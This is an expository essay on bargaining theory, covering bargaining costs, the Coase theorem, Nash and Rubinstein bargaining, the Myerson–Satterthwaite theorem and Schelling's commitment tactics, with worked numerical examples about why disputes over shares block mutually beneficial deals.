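# Bargaining costs and global coordination: how disputes over dividing the gains block deals that would benefit everyone

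## What bargaining costs are and why they are puzzling

Bargaining costs are the value that people, firms or states lose because they dispute how to divide the gains from an agreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term this way in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about artificial intelligence that surpasses human ability, and gives a simple example. Two people could make a deal that would earn them a dollar in total, but each feels she deserves sixty cents and refuses to settle for less. Their demands add up to more than the profit, so they make no deal and both get nothing.

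*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) lists problems, such as arms races and a race to colonise space, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. In his later book, Bostrom asks why states leave so many shared gains unclaimed, among them smaller military budgets and healthier fish stocks. Much of his answer concerns compliance, since monitoring and enforcing a treaty can be expensive or impossible. Once he sets compliance aside, he calls bargaining costs "perhaps the major remaining issue". In a note, he describes two other obstacles as relatively minor when the stakes are enormous: the cost of searching for policies that suit everyone, and a preference some parties may have for autonomy.

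That ranking is a conjecture, which Bostrom supports with the dollar example but no data. He grants that people frequently reach agreement, though it often takes a good deal of time and patience.

### Telling bargaining costs from other obstacles

Parties face an enforcement problem when they agree on terms but cannot make each other keep them. Two nuclear rivals might both be safer without their bombs, yet they could agree on every clause of a disarmament treaty and still not sign it, because each fears that the other will hide a few bombs. Bostrom's two people, by contrast, do not suspect each other of cheating but fail to agree on terms.

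Free-riding is a third obstacle. A country that refuses to join a limit on fishing can still fish in the waters that the limit restores. *When Transaction Costs Restore Efficiency* (Udvari, 2018) describes why refusing can benefit a party even when everyone expects it. The remaining parties are still better off with a binding agreement among themselves, so a party that announces early that it will not contribute can count on the others to do so.

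Bargaining failures, enforcement problems and free-riding can look much the same from outside, because in each case talks end without a signature. One way to separate them is to imagine that an arbitrator names a division that both sides prefer to no deal. If they would now sign and comply, the dispute over shares was the obstacle. If they would still expect cheating, they have an enforcement problem. If one of them would still rather stay out and benefit from what others do, it is free-riding. The test is harder to apply in practice, because a state that stays out of a treaty may be free-riding or may be waiting for a better offer.

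### The vocabulary, on one dollar

*Modeling Bargaining* (Rubinstein 2005) describes a bargaining situation as a mixture of common and conflicting interests, in which the parties all want to reach an agreement but prefer different ones.

The surplus is how much more the parties would have in total with an agreement than without one, here a dollar. The disagreement point is what each party gets without an agreement, here nothing. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to the disagreement point, here every split that leaves each person with something. A bargaining failure occurs when the range contains at least one division and the parties still reach no agreement.

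An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Splitting a dollar fifty-fifty is Pareto-efficient, and so is splitting it ninety-nine to one. Taking forty-five cents each and leaving ten unclaimed is inefficient, as is the standoff in which both hold out for sixty, because fifty each would be better for both. Efficiency therefore rules out waste but doesn't determine which of the efficient splits to choose. People quarrel over that choice because, among those splits, every extra cent for one person is a cent less for the other.

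The loss from such a quarrel can take four forms:

- The parties make no deal, and the whole dollar is lost.
- They agree late. If a dollar next year is worth ninety cents today, a year of argument costs ten cents.
- They agree on time but spend resources on the haggling. If each pays a negotiator fifteen cents to fight over the split, seventy cents remain.
- They agree on a worse deal because it is easier to divide. They might choose a project that pays eighty cents in two equal parts over one that pays a dollar to only one of them.

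Haggling expenses are hard to tell apart from the ordinary costs of contracting. Udvari counts a lawyer's fee for writing an enforceable contract, and a supervisor's fee for checking that both sides perform, as costs of making an agreement binding. The same lawyer may also spend hours arguing about price. Only those hours are bargaining costs, and an invoice will rarely list them separately.

### The Coase theorem and what it leaves open

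A well-known argument in economics implies that such losses should not exist. Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" dealt with harms that one party's business imposes on another. Suppose a factory's smoke costs the laundry next door $100, and a filter would cost $60. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the laundry can pay it between $60 and $100 to install one. Bargaining leads to the efficient outcome in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for the filter.

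The general claim, known as the Coase theorem, is that parties who can bargain without transaction costs will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase's essay was entirely verbal and contained no theorem, according to *The Coase Theorem* (2020), a post on the Conversable Economist blog. *Educating Alice*, an article on the theorem's lessons, says George Stigler named it in 1966. It also quotes a fuller wording that assumes rational parties, no transaction costs and no legal impediments to bargaining. Medema's long literature survey, *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020), still found the theorem ambiguous enough to construct a version that is valid as economic logic.

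Much of the ambiguity is about what counts as a transaction cost. In the factory example the surplus is $40, and the laundry and the factory can fight over every dollar of it. Suppose they fight until the laundry closes. If the fight counts as a transaction cost, the theorem still holds, but only because it now amounts to the claim that parties reach efficient deals unless something stops them. If transaction costs are only fees, travel and paperwork, the theorem makes a real prediction, and Bostrom's two people are a counterexample, because they need no lawyer and still lose the dollar when neither will compromise.

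When more than two parties bargain, they can lose part of the surplus even if no one is stubborn. Udvari studies groups that form by negotiation and divide their surplus equally. In an illustrative case, three firms together could earn 14, any two could earn 10, and one alone earns nothing. Equal shares give each firm 4.67 in the group of three and 5 in a pair, so two firms sign with each other and shut out the third. This loses 4 even though negotiating costs nothing. If any agreement instead costs 3, each firm nets 3.50 in a pair and 3.67 in the full group, so all three sign. Their total after the charge is 11, compared with 10 for the pair when negotiating was free. Udvari's main finding is that a transaction cost can *raise* the surplus in this way.

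The result depends heavily on the rule of equal division, which makes the worse deal attractive. If the third firm could offer to join for a share of 1, the other two would get 6.50 each and would gladly include it.

### Nash's solution

The Coase theorem does not specify who gets what. Economists long thought that theory could not determine this and left it to "bargaining ability", until the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. He set down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, without describing the negotiation itself, and proved that only one settlement meets them all.

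The conditions are these. No other available deal is better for both parties. If the situation is symmetric between the two, so is the settlement. Taking away deals that they would not have chosen anyway changes nothing. Changing the scale on which either person's utility (a numerical measure of preference) is expressed changes nothing either. The settlement that satisfies them is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

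(u₁ − q₁) × (u₂ − q₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities that the deal gives the two people, and q₁ and q₂ are what they get without it. On the dollar, counting utility in cents, an even split gives the highest product, 50 × 50 = 2,500, compared with 2,400 for a sixty-forty split and 900 for ninety-ten. If one person would have twenty cents without a deal, the surplus shrinks to eighty cents, each person gains forty, and the settlement is sixty to forty. So a demand for sixty cents can be reasonable, but not for both people at once.

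The proof starts by choosing the utility scales so that the deal with the largest product sits at (1, 1). No available pair of utilities can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree to toss a weighted coin between that deal and (1, 1), and some weighting would give a product above 1, the maximum. The set of deals therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and has (1, 1) in the middle of its outer edge. If every point in the square were available, (1, 1) would be the only choice that satisfied both symmetry and efficiency. Cutting the square back to the deals that exist removes only points that were not chosen, so (1, 1) remains the answer.

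Nash also gave an example of a barter that shows how a dispute over shares can distort a deal. Bill and Jack swap household objects and have no money. In the settlement, Bill gives Jack several objects, including a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill had kept the ball, they would have gained 14 and 4, a product of 56. If these numbers are read as dollars, the ball goes to the person who values it less, and the total gain is 17 instead of 18. Bill gives up the ball because he has no better way to raise Jack's share. If they had money, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack 5, and each would gain 9, which removes the distortion. A payment like this, which compensates a party for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse, is called a side payment.

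Nash's solution can't explain why deals fail, though, because it assumes that the bargainers reach an efficient agreement. Nash thought it reasonable that two rational people "would simply agree", and his theory gives the terms on which they would do so.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, derived agreement from the moves the bargainers make. Suppose Ann and Bob have a dollar to divide. Ann proposes a split. Bob either accepts, which ends the bargaining, or refuses and makes his own proposal in the next round. The rounds can continue forever. The only pressure to agree is impatience, measured by a discount factor d. If d = 0.9, a dollar one round from now is worth ninety cents today. Both know the rules and the value of d.

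To see what happens, let x be the share that a person can expect when it is her turn to propose. If Bob refuses Ann's offer, he becomes the proposer in a game identical to the one Ann faces now, one round later. He can expect x then, which is worth d × x to him today. He will refuse anything less. Ann has no reason to give him more. She therefore offers exactly d × x and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − d × x, and so x = 1 / (1 + d)

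With d = 0.9, Ann gets about 52.6 cents and Bob 47.4. Bob accepts because getting 52.6 cents a round later is worth only 47.4 cents to him now. Ann has no reason to stall either, since an offer that Bob was bound to refuse would leave her with 47.4 cents a round later, worth 42.6 today. Delay would reduce their combined gains from 100 cents to 90 in today's value, so Ann can give Bob as much as he would get by waiting and still keep the ten cents that delay would have destroyed. As long as delay destroys something and both parties can calculate how much, some offer today is better for both than the best they can expect tomorrow.

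Bob cannot get sixty cents just by insisting on it, because Rubinstein counts a threat only if the person making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Game theorists call this requirement subgame perfection. If Bob turns down 47.4 cents and then demands sixty, he leaves Ann forty, and she does better by refusing and making her own proposal a round later. Bob knows this, and Ann knows that he knows, so his threat to hold out for sixty is not credible and Bostrom's standoff cannot arise.

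*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof by Shaked and Sutton that no other equilibrium exists. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer could get in any equilibrium. The responder can secure at least m by refusing and proposing next, so M is at most 1 − d × m. She can get at most M by doing this, so m is at least 1 − d × M. Together, these inequalities imply that M − m is at most d × (M − m). Since d is below 1, M and m must be equal.

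Unequal patience changes the split but not the timing of the agreement. If Ann's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.8, Ann gets about 71 cents, and they still agree in the first round. When the two are equally patient and the time between offers approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches fifty-fifty, which is Nash's solution. Binmore and colleagues explain that the split also approaches Nash's solution if the parties do not mind waiting but each refusal carries a small risk that the talks will collapse.

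In the alternating-offers model, the disagreement point should reflect the parties' income while they remain stuck, such as what a firm and its workers live on during a strike. An outside offer affects the split only if it exceeds what a party would get by staying. A chance to walk away with twenty cents doesn't help Ann if bargaining brings her more, because she would never use it.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

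Rational people with full information may still not settle at once, as examples from Binmore and colleagues show. Suppose that each round of talks costs both parties the same fixed sum rather than a percentage of the dollar they are dividing. Many equilibria then exist, and if the sum is small, in some of them the parties refuse one or more offers before agreeing. These delays need not disappear when the parties can exchange offers faster. With three parties who must all consent and who are not too impatient (d of at least one half), any division can be an equilibrium.

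Other models have similar results. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the parties' payoffs during a disagreement depend on what they do in the meantime, and the model predicts many possible outcomes instead of one. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, built a model in which bargainers choose how tough to be. A tougher bargainer gets a larger share but raises the risk that talks break down. The bargainers end up with an even split, because whoever has the larger share has more to lose and becomes less tough, but talks still sometimes break down.

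These exceptions depend on particular structures, and the benchmark for two informed people dividing a known sum is still an immediate deal. The size of the sum doesn't matter. If a treaty worth billions replaced the dollar, the parties would still agree on the same shares in the first round. Yet strikes, lawsuits and treaty talks drag on for months or years, and some never end in a deal. Informed, patient and rational parties should settle on the first day, so when real negotiations stall over shares, at least one assumption behind that prediction must be false. For instance, a party may be hiding what it would accept, or may have bound itself to a demand it can no longer lower.

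## Theory: when each side hides what it would accept

In Rubinstein's model, Ann can work out exactly what Bob will accept. Real negotiators rarely can, because each side hides its limit to avoid being pushed to it. In economics, private information is anything a party knows about its own values, costs or strength that the other cannot verify. Private information on just one side is enough to block deals that would benefit both.

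### One seller names a price

A seller owns an object that is worth nothing to her. A buyer values it at some amount between $0 and $1. He knows the amount, but she knows only that every amount in that range is equally likely. She names a price, and he takes it or leaves it.

At a price of p, the buyer accepts if his value is above p, which happens with probability 1 − p. The seller's expected profit is therefore p × (1 − p), which is highest at a price of 50 cents, where it equals 25 cents. At that price, a buyer who values the object at 40 cents does not buy it, although any price below 40 cents would have left both of them better off.

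Half of the possible deals fail in this way, though all of them were worth making. Less than half of the surplus is lost, because the buyers who walk away are those who value the object least. If every deal went through, the expected surplus would be 50 cents. At a price of 50 cents, there is an even chance of a sale to a buyer who values the object at 75 cents on average, so the expected surplus is 37.5 cents, a quarter less. The seller can know all this and still charge 50 cents, because at 40 cents she would sell more often but her expected profit would fall from 25 cents to 24.

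The same thing happens when the buyer makes the only offer. A buyer who offers his full value gains nothing from the trade, so he offers less and sometimes loses a deal that would have benefited both sides (Zhang 2017, *Resolving Informational Inefficiencies In Bilateral Trade*).

A different rule would save all the deals in the first example. If a law fixed the price at zero, every buyer would take the object and the seller would lose nothing. Deals fail there because the seller can name the price, which raises the question of whether better rules could always save every worthwhile deal.

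### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this hope fails once both sides have secrets. They considered one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, under these conditions:

- Each party knows its own value for the object, and that value gives no clue to the other's.
- The seller's value (her cost of giving up the object) can lie anywhere in one range and the buyer's anywhere in another. The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worth making.
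- Taking part is voluntary. A party that knows its own value and expects to lose will stay away.
- No outsider contributes money.

Both parties also care only about their expected gain in money. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only then.

"Procedure" here covers haggling, auctions, arbitration and anything else the two parties might try. Myerson and Satterthwaite dealt with all of these at once by using an argument called the revelation principle. For any negotiation, we can imagine a mediator who privately asks each party for its true value and then plays the strategy that party would have used. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original negotiation, so its strategy was not the best one. A mediator can therefore achieve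 anything that negotiators can, with honest reports, so it is enough to show that no mediator can make every worthwhile trade happen.

Getting both sides to report honestly can cost a mediator money. A seller who receives whatever cost she reports will exaggerate it, and a buyer who pays whatever value he reports will understate it. To prevent this, the mediator can charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither can then get a better price by lying. But if the seller's cost is 30 cents and the buyer's value is 70, the buyer pays 30 and the seller receives 70, so each gains 40. Their gains total 80 cents, while the trade creates only 40 cents of value, and the mediator has to cover the difference.

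The mediator can't recover the missing 40 cents through an entry fee, as the survey *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains. Because the mediator can't tell who stands to gain a lot, the fee has to be low enough that even the seller with the highest possible cost and the buyer with the lowest possible value will pay it. If both ranges run from $0 to $1, these two expect no gain from trade and will pay nothing. A cleverer scheme won't help, because every scheme that secures honest reports and all worthwhile trades gives each party the same expected gain as this one, apart from a fixed fee.

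When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the shortfall is easy to calculate. The buyer's value is the higher one half the time, and the gap between the two then averages 1/3, so the full expected gain from trade is 1/6. The mediator pays out this gain twice and is short by 1/6. An outsider would have to contribute as much as the trade is worth. The general formula for the smallest sufficient subsidy is

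∫ (1 − F_b(t)) × F_s(t) dt

where F_b(t) is the probability that the buyer's value is below t, F_s(t) is the probability that the seller's cost is below t, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. In the uniform case it is the integral of (1 − t) × t from 0 to 1, which again gives 1/6.

Without the second condition, a scheme can sometimes capture all the gains from trade. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3. Trade is worthwhile only when the cost is $1 and the value is $3, and in that case both sides accept a fixed price of $2. If every cost and value in between is also possible, however unlikely, no scheme captures all the gains.

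### How much two parties lose

The theorem rules out full efficiency, but two parties can get fairly close to it. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied an auction in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade. With uniformly distributed values, the auction has an equilibrium in which a seller with cost c asks for (2/3)c + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers (2/3)v + 1/12.

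Most traders shade their prices in their own favour. A seller with a cost of 30 cents asks for 45, and a buyer with a value of 50 cents offers just under 42, so they make no deal and miss a joint gain of 20 cents. When traders shade prices this way, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25 cents.

This rule blocks 7/16 of the worthwhile trades but still captures 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%, because the blocked trades are the least valuable. They would have yielded about 12 cents on average, compared with 50 cents for the trades that go through. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can do better in the uniform case. Under any procedure, completed trades must yield an average gain of at least 50 cents. If all worthwhile trades went through, the average would be only about 33 cents, so some of the small ones have to fail.

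Cruder rules also do reasonably well. A fixed price of 50 cents, which each side can only accept or refuse, captures three quarters of the possible gain in the uniform case. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) proved more generally that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, any fixed price between the two medians captures at least half of the possible gain. He also found that the share lost tends to shrink as the possible gain grows.

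This makes hidden information a less likely explanation when hugely beneficial two-party deals fail, at least when the gain is large compared with what the parties don't know about each other. Large sums alone don't prevent failure. If every value in the uniform example were a billion times higher, 7/16 of the worthwhile trades would still fail. The 84% figure is also a maximum, which actual bargainers may not reach. Researchers have measured the loss in used-car sales, and their data are a better guide to practice.

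### Waiting as proof

The ceiling also depends on people walking away for good when the buyer's price is below the seller's. Ausubel and colleagues doubt they would. In 7/32 of all meetings, the two written prices show that a trade would benefit both sides, but the rules forbid it. Most people would then start talking again. But if they expect a second chance, they have reason to write down different prices from the start, and the equilibrium may no longer hold.

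Further rounds of talks cannot achieve more than the theorem allows. Suppose a year's delay halves the value of a deal to both sides. A deal reached a year late is then worth as much as an even chance of a deal today, so the theorem's limits on how often people can trade also apply to how soon they can. McAfee describes a result by Ausubel and Deneckere in which every worthwhile trade eventually happens, but overall efficiency is no higher because delay wastes as much as failed deals would have.

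A bargainer can use delay to prove a claim that the other side would otherwise have no reason to believe. Every buyer would like the seller to think that he values the object very little, so she has no reason to believe him when he says so. Suppose she asks for $50 today and is expected to ask for $40 next month, and that a month's wait reduces the value of any gain by a fifth. A buyer who values the object at $100 gains $50 by accepting now. Waiting would bring him $60 next month, which is worth $48 today, so he accepts. A buyer who values it at $60 would gain $10 now or $20 next month, which is worth $16 today, so he waits. Only buyers who value the object at less than $90 are willing to wait, so a refusal tells the seller that the buyer's value is below $90 and gives her a reason to lower her price.

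Strikes can work the same way. A highly profitable company loses more than a struggling one each day its factory is idle. If both claim they can't afford a raise, the struggling company can prove it by sitting through a strike that the profitable one would have granted a raise to avoid. Ausubel and colleagues apply the idea to long lawsuits as well as strikes, and political scientists have similar theories about war. In each case, the conflict destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would have been better off settling on the same terms at the start.

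This theory explains why rational people might delay, but it's much less useful for predicting how long they will. When both sides can make offers, a bargaining game with private information usually has many equilibria. A party that makes an unexpected offer may look desperate, and fear of looking desperate can support very different patterns of play. The type of secret also matters. If the parties know each other's values and are unsure only about each other's patience, they can trade at once at a price between those values.

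### Many parties with vetoes

Hidden information does far more damage when a large group has to agree unanimously. For example, suppose a village is considering a flood wall that would cost $250 per household. Each household's benefit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only that household knows the amount. With ten households, the total benefit exceeds the total cost in over 99% of cases. But if each household has to pay an equal share and has a veto, the wall goes ahead only if all ten benefits are above $250, which has a probability of 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. With twenty households, the probability is 0.3%.

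The village could try to charge people according to how much they benefit, but it would have to ask them how much that is. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain that those who gain from a change understate their gains to pay less, while those who lose exaggerate their losses to receive more compensation. Only the fear that a lie will stop the project restrains them. That risk is serious with two people, but with a thousand, a single report hardly affects the decision, so almost nothing discourages lying. The most the village can collect from each household approaches what the least interested household would pay, which here is nothing.

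Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them and the values are independent. They proved that, under very mild further conditions, the probability that the group reaches a worthwhile yes goes to zero as the group grows, whatever rule it uses to decide. They also constructed a case where this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

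People often know a good deal about their neighbours' interests. Lehrer and Neeman allow for this by letting people's values correlate closely with those of people near them and hardly at all with those of people farther away. They assume an anonymous decision rule, which depends on which values people report and not on who reports them. In a large group, the outcome then stops depending on what anyone wants, and the group either stays close to the status quo or forces some members to accept a loss.

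Larger numbers make agreement harder here because each member can block the deal. In a market with many buyers and sellers, a trader who holds out for too much can be replaced. According to Ausubel and colleagues, the inefficiency in such a market falls at least as fast as 1/m², where m is the number of traders on each side. A group also does better if it can act without everyone's consent. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, found that a large economy can provide the efficient amount of a public good and cover the cost, because no individual can affect the outcome alone and so no individual gains by lying. Coalitions can still block it, however. Battaglini and Palfrey found that when the chance of successful collective action falls to zero as a group grows, it falls much more slowly if the group is well organised, so even very large groups can have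 a significant chance of success.

A treaty that every state must ratify resembles the village more than the market, since no other country can take the place of a large emitter or a nuclear power. I would expect the village example to overstate the problem, though. -- 

Governments can study one another's economies and armed forces, so their gains from a treaty are less private than the villagers' benefits. There are also fewer than two hundred governments.

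### When hidden information need not block a deal

Each condition of the theorem suggests a way around it. The simplest case is when both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. If the seller's cost is between $0 and $40 and the buyer's value is between $60 and $100, a fixed price of $50 benefits both, and neither has to reveal their cost or value. But both still have to accept that price. In the first example, everyone also knew that a sale was worthwhile, yet half the deals failed because the seller could choose her price.

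Knowing for certain that a deal would create value also doesn't help when one side's secret affects what the deal is worth to the other. Ausubel and colleagues give a version of George Akerlof's used-car problem. Suppose a car is worth between $0 and $10,000 to its seller, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the seller knows its quality. At a price of $6,000, she sells only if the car is worth less than that to her, so the cars on offer are worth $3,000 to their sellers on average and $4,500 to the buyer. He would overpay at that price or any other. No procedure produces any trade, although every trade would create value. The problem disappears only if the car is worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the seller.

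Shared ownership can weaken the incentive to misstate what something is worth. A seller wants to overstate its value and a buyer wants to understate it, but partners who each own part of a business may not know which of them will buy the other out. A partner who exaggerates gets a better price if she sells but pays more if she buys. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners can always transfer the whole business to whoever values it most if their shares are not too unequal. For two partners with uniform values, this works as long as neither owns more than about 79%. It never works with a single owner, even when she faces many possible buyers. Contrary to the Coase theorem, who holds the rights at the start can therefore determine whether the outcome is efficient. The result is of limited use where ownership is already one-sided, as it is for most territory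 and most weapons.

Negotiators can also put many issues into one package. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who has four rugs to sell to Bob. Each rug is worth 0 or 8 to her and 2 or 10 to him, and each of the four possible pairs of values applies to exactly one rug. Bob values three of the rugs more than Alice does, so selling him those three would produce a total gain of 14. Both know this, but neither knows which rugs the other values highly.

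If they bargain over each rug separately, they cannot reach the efficient result in any equilibrium. Alice would have to offer each of the two rugs she doesn't care about for 2 or less, and she is tempted to ask for more in case Bob values that rug at 10. If they can make offers for whole sets of rugs, every equilibrium is efficient. Alice can offer the two rugs she doesn't care about plus Bob's choice of one of the others, all for about 15. Bob chooses the one he values at 10, receives rugs worth 22 to him, and gains 7. Alice gives up rugs worth 8 to her and also gains 7. She doesn't need to find out which rug he prefers, and if either of them misled the other about particular rugs, they would only reduce the total gain, which both already know.

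Jackson and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why strikes are so rare. They cite John Kennan's finding that strikes took up no more than half of one percent of American working days in any year between 1948 and 2005. Labour contracts cover wages, pensions, sick leave and much else, so the two sides may have a good idea of the total gain even if they know little about each item. This depends on the items being largely independent, so that surprises cancel out. If one hidden fact, such as a government's fear of losing office, affected its position on every issue, adding issues would not make the total clearer. Even slight uncertainty about the total allows many more equilibria, including some in which a party draws extreme conclusions from an unexpected offer. Jackson and colleagues get back to an efficient outcome by assuming that the parties occasionally make small mistakes.

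When a deal covers only a few issues, whether it can be fully efficient depends on how the issues fit together and who owns what. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties and two different assets, where each party privately knows its value for each asset and for the pair. Suppose two firms each own one patent, and the patents are worth much more together. Full efficiency is then possible for some distributions of values, because a firm may be willing to pay more to complete the pair than the other firm could ever want for its single patent. If one firm owns both patents, selling the pair is much like selling a single object, and the earlier impossibility result applies again.

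The pattern reverses for assets that can substitute for each other. Efficiency is impossible when each party owns one, and sometimes possible when one party owns both. The second finding requires that owning both assets can be worse than owning just one, as with patents with maintenance fees or property with debts. A country that links two issues in a negotiation therefore can't assume the link will help.

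The theorem also assumes that an object is worth a fixed sum to its owner, however rich or poor she is. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this assumption and found that efficient trade is often possible. In their simplest example, people enjoy the object more the more money they have. If the seller has $60 and the buyer $40, they can hold a lottery in which the winner gets the object and all $100, with a 60% chance of winning for the seller and 40% for the buyer. The seller does as well on average as if she kept what she has, and the buyer does better. Neither has to report how much the object is worth to them, so neither can gain by lying. It's hard to imagine two governments agreeing to a gamble like this. The general result also requires either that preferences depend only weakly on the private information or that the range of uncertainty is small, and the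 scope for efficient trade shrinks as preferences approach those in the original theorem.

A well-informed broker can secure every worthwhile trade and still make a profit, which an ordinary mediator can't do. Zhang returns to the case where values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and assumes that the broker knows whether each value lies in the bottom, middle or top third. When the seller's cost is in the bottom third and the buyer's value is in the top third, the broker buys at 1/3, sells at 2/3 and keeps the difference. When both values are in the same third, he uses the profit from those trades to subsidise honest reports, at an average cost of 1/18. When they are in neighbouring thirds and the buyer's is higher, a fixed price at the boundary between them secures the trade. Across all cases, the broker earns 1/54 on average.

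The scheme fails if the broker knows only which half of its range each value is in, because no pair of prices would then earn him a profit. His motives also matter. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that if a broker with no inside information controlled the only channel for trade and wanted to earn as much as possible, he would let the parties trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by at least 1/2. Half of the possible gain would be lost.

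## Theory: when each side waits or binds itself

Two parties can fail to agree even if neither has private information. Ausubel and colleagues, who attribute costly disputes to private information, mention two other explanations in a footnote. Bargainers may try to bind themselves to a demand without knowing whether the attempt will work. Some bargaining games also have several equilibria, and each side may be playing a different one. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about both problems in the 1950s.

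### No resting place

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) asks what happens when each side knows the other's limit. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $15,000. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. But if the buyer calls $17,000 his final offer, the seller knows he would pay $18,000 rather than lose the house. If she insists on $18,000, he knows she would take $17,000. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. A bargainer concedes only when he believes that the other won't, and that belief depends on what he thinks the other believes about him.

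Rubinstein's model avoids this circle because the bargainers take turns on a fixed schedule and every refusal leaves them worse off. In many real talks, either side can speak at any time, and delay does little harm until a deadline. Crawford (2013) points out in his lecture slides, *Behavioural Economics*, that only the lowest share each party will accept by the deadline matters in such talks. Any efficient split can be an equilibrium. If Ann will take no less than seventy cents of the dollar and Bob no less than thirty, neither can gain by changing position, but the same is true if Ann's minimum is thirty and Bob's is seventy. Crawford concludes that bargainers have a coordination problem even when they are fully informed.

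Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the two sides' expectations must converge on a division from which neither expects the other to retreat. A focal point is a division that stands out, so that each side expects the other to expect it. When two people divide a dollar, the obvious focal point is an even split. Round numbers also stand out. Schelling doubted that a union could commit itself to a wage of $2.07½, because nothing distinguishes that figure from $2.02¼. But it could hold out for $2.00, or for a principle such as "cost-of-living increases" that happens to produce $2.07½.

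Focal points help less when there are two. Countries that share the cost of a project might split it equally or in proportion to income, and each can sincerely defend the rule under which it pays less.

### Binding oneself

A bargainer can also settle the price by making it impossible for himself to retreat. In Schelling's example, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, she can sell for $16,000 or not at all. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", since the buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more.

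Negotiators seldom place bets, but they can commit themselves in other ways. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 can persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. Management can then see that the leaders might lose their jobs if they compromised. A government whose legislature has fixed its position by law can hold that position more firmly than one free to make the best deal it can. Schelling adds that a party can use its reputation in this way only if both its opening demand and the final terms become public. Two sides that fear a stalemate may therefore agree to talk in secret.

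In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea of binding oneself in graduate school and then saw it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. It is hard to establish how often negotiators use the tactic deliberately because, as he conceded in 1956, an observer can seldom tell a calculated use from an intuitive or accidental one. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that he misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used to illustrate his approach.

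If only one party can bind itself, doing so changes how the gains are divided but doesn't reduce them. When both can, the gains may be lost. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If two people bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins, so each has reason to hurry (some writers expect a similar race between AI systems that can bind themselves). If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding promise before the other's letter arrives. If the buyer has sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, they can't trade, even though both would gladly have settled on $17,000.

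### A game with two demands

A small game can model the crossing letters. Ann and Bob each write down a demand for either sixty or forty cents without seeing the other's. If both ask for forty, they split the remaining twenty cents equally. Each cell gives Ann's payoff in cents, then Bob's.

| | Bob asks for 60 | Bob asks for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann asks for 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| Ann asks for 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

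Ann should ask for sixty if she is sure that Bob will ask for forty, and for forty if she is sure that he will ask for sixty. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one person asks for sixty and the other for forty. Neither equilibrium wastes anything, but each person prefers the one in which they get sixty.

There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each asks for sixty with the same probability p. People choose at random only if both demands are worth the same to them. When Ann asks for sixty, she gets it if Bob asks for forty, which has probability 1 − p. When she asks for forty, she gets forty if Bob asks high and fifty if he asks low. The two are equal when

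60 × (1 − p) = 40 × p + 50 × (1 − p)

This simplifies to 10 × (1 − p) = 40 × p, so p = 0.2. Both people ask high 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and those deals fail. Each person gets an average of 48 cents (60 × 0.8), two cents less than from an even split.

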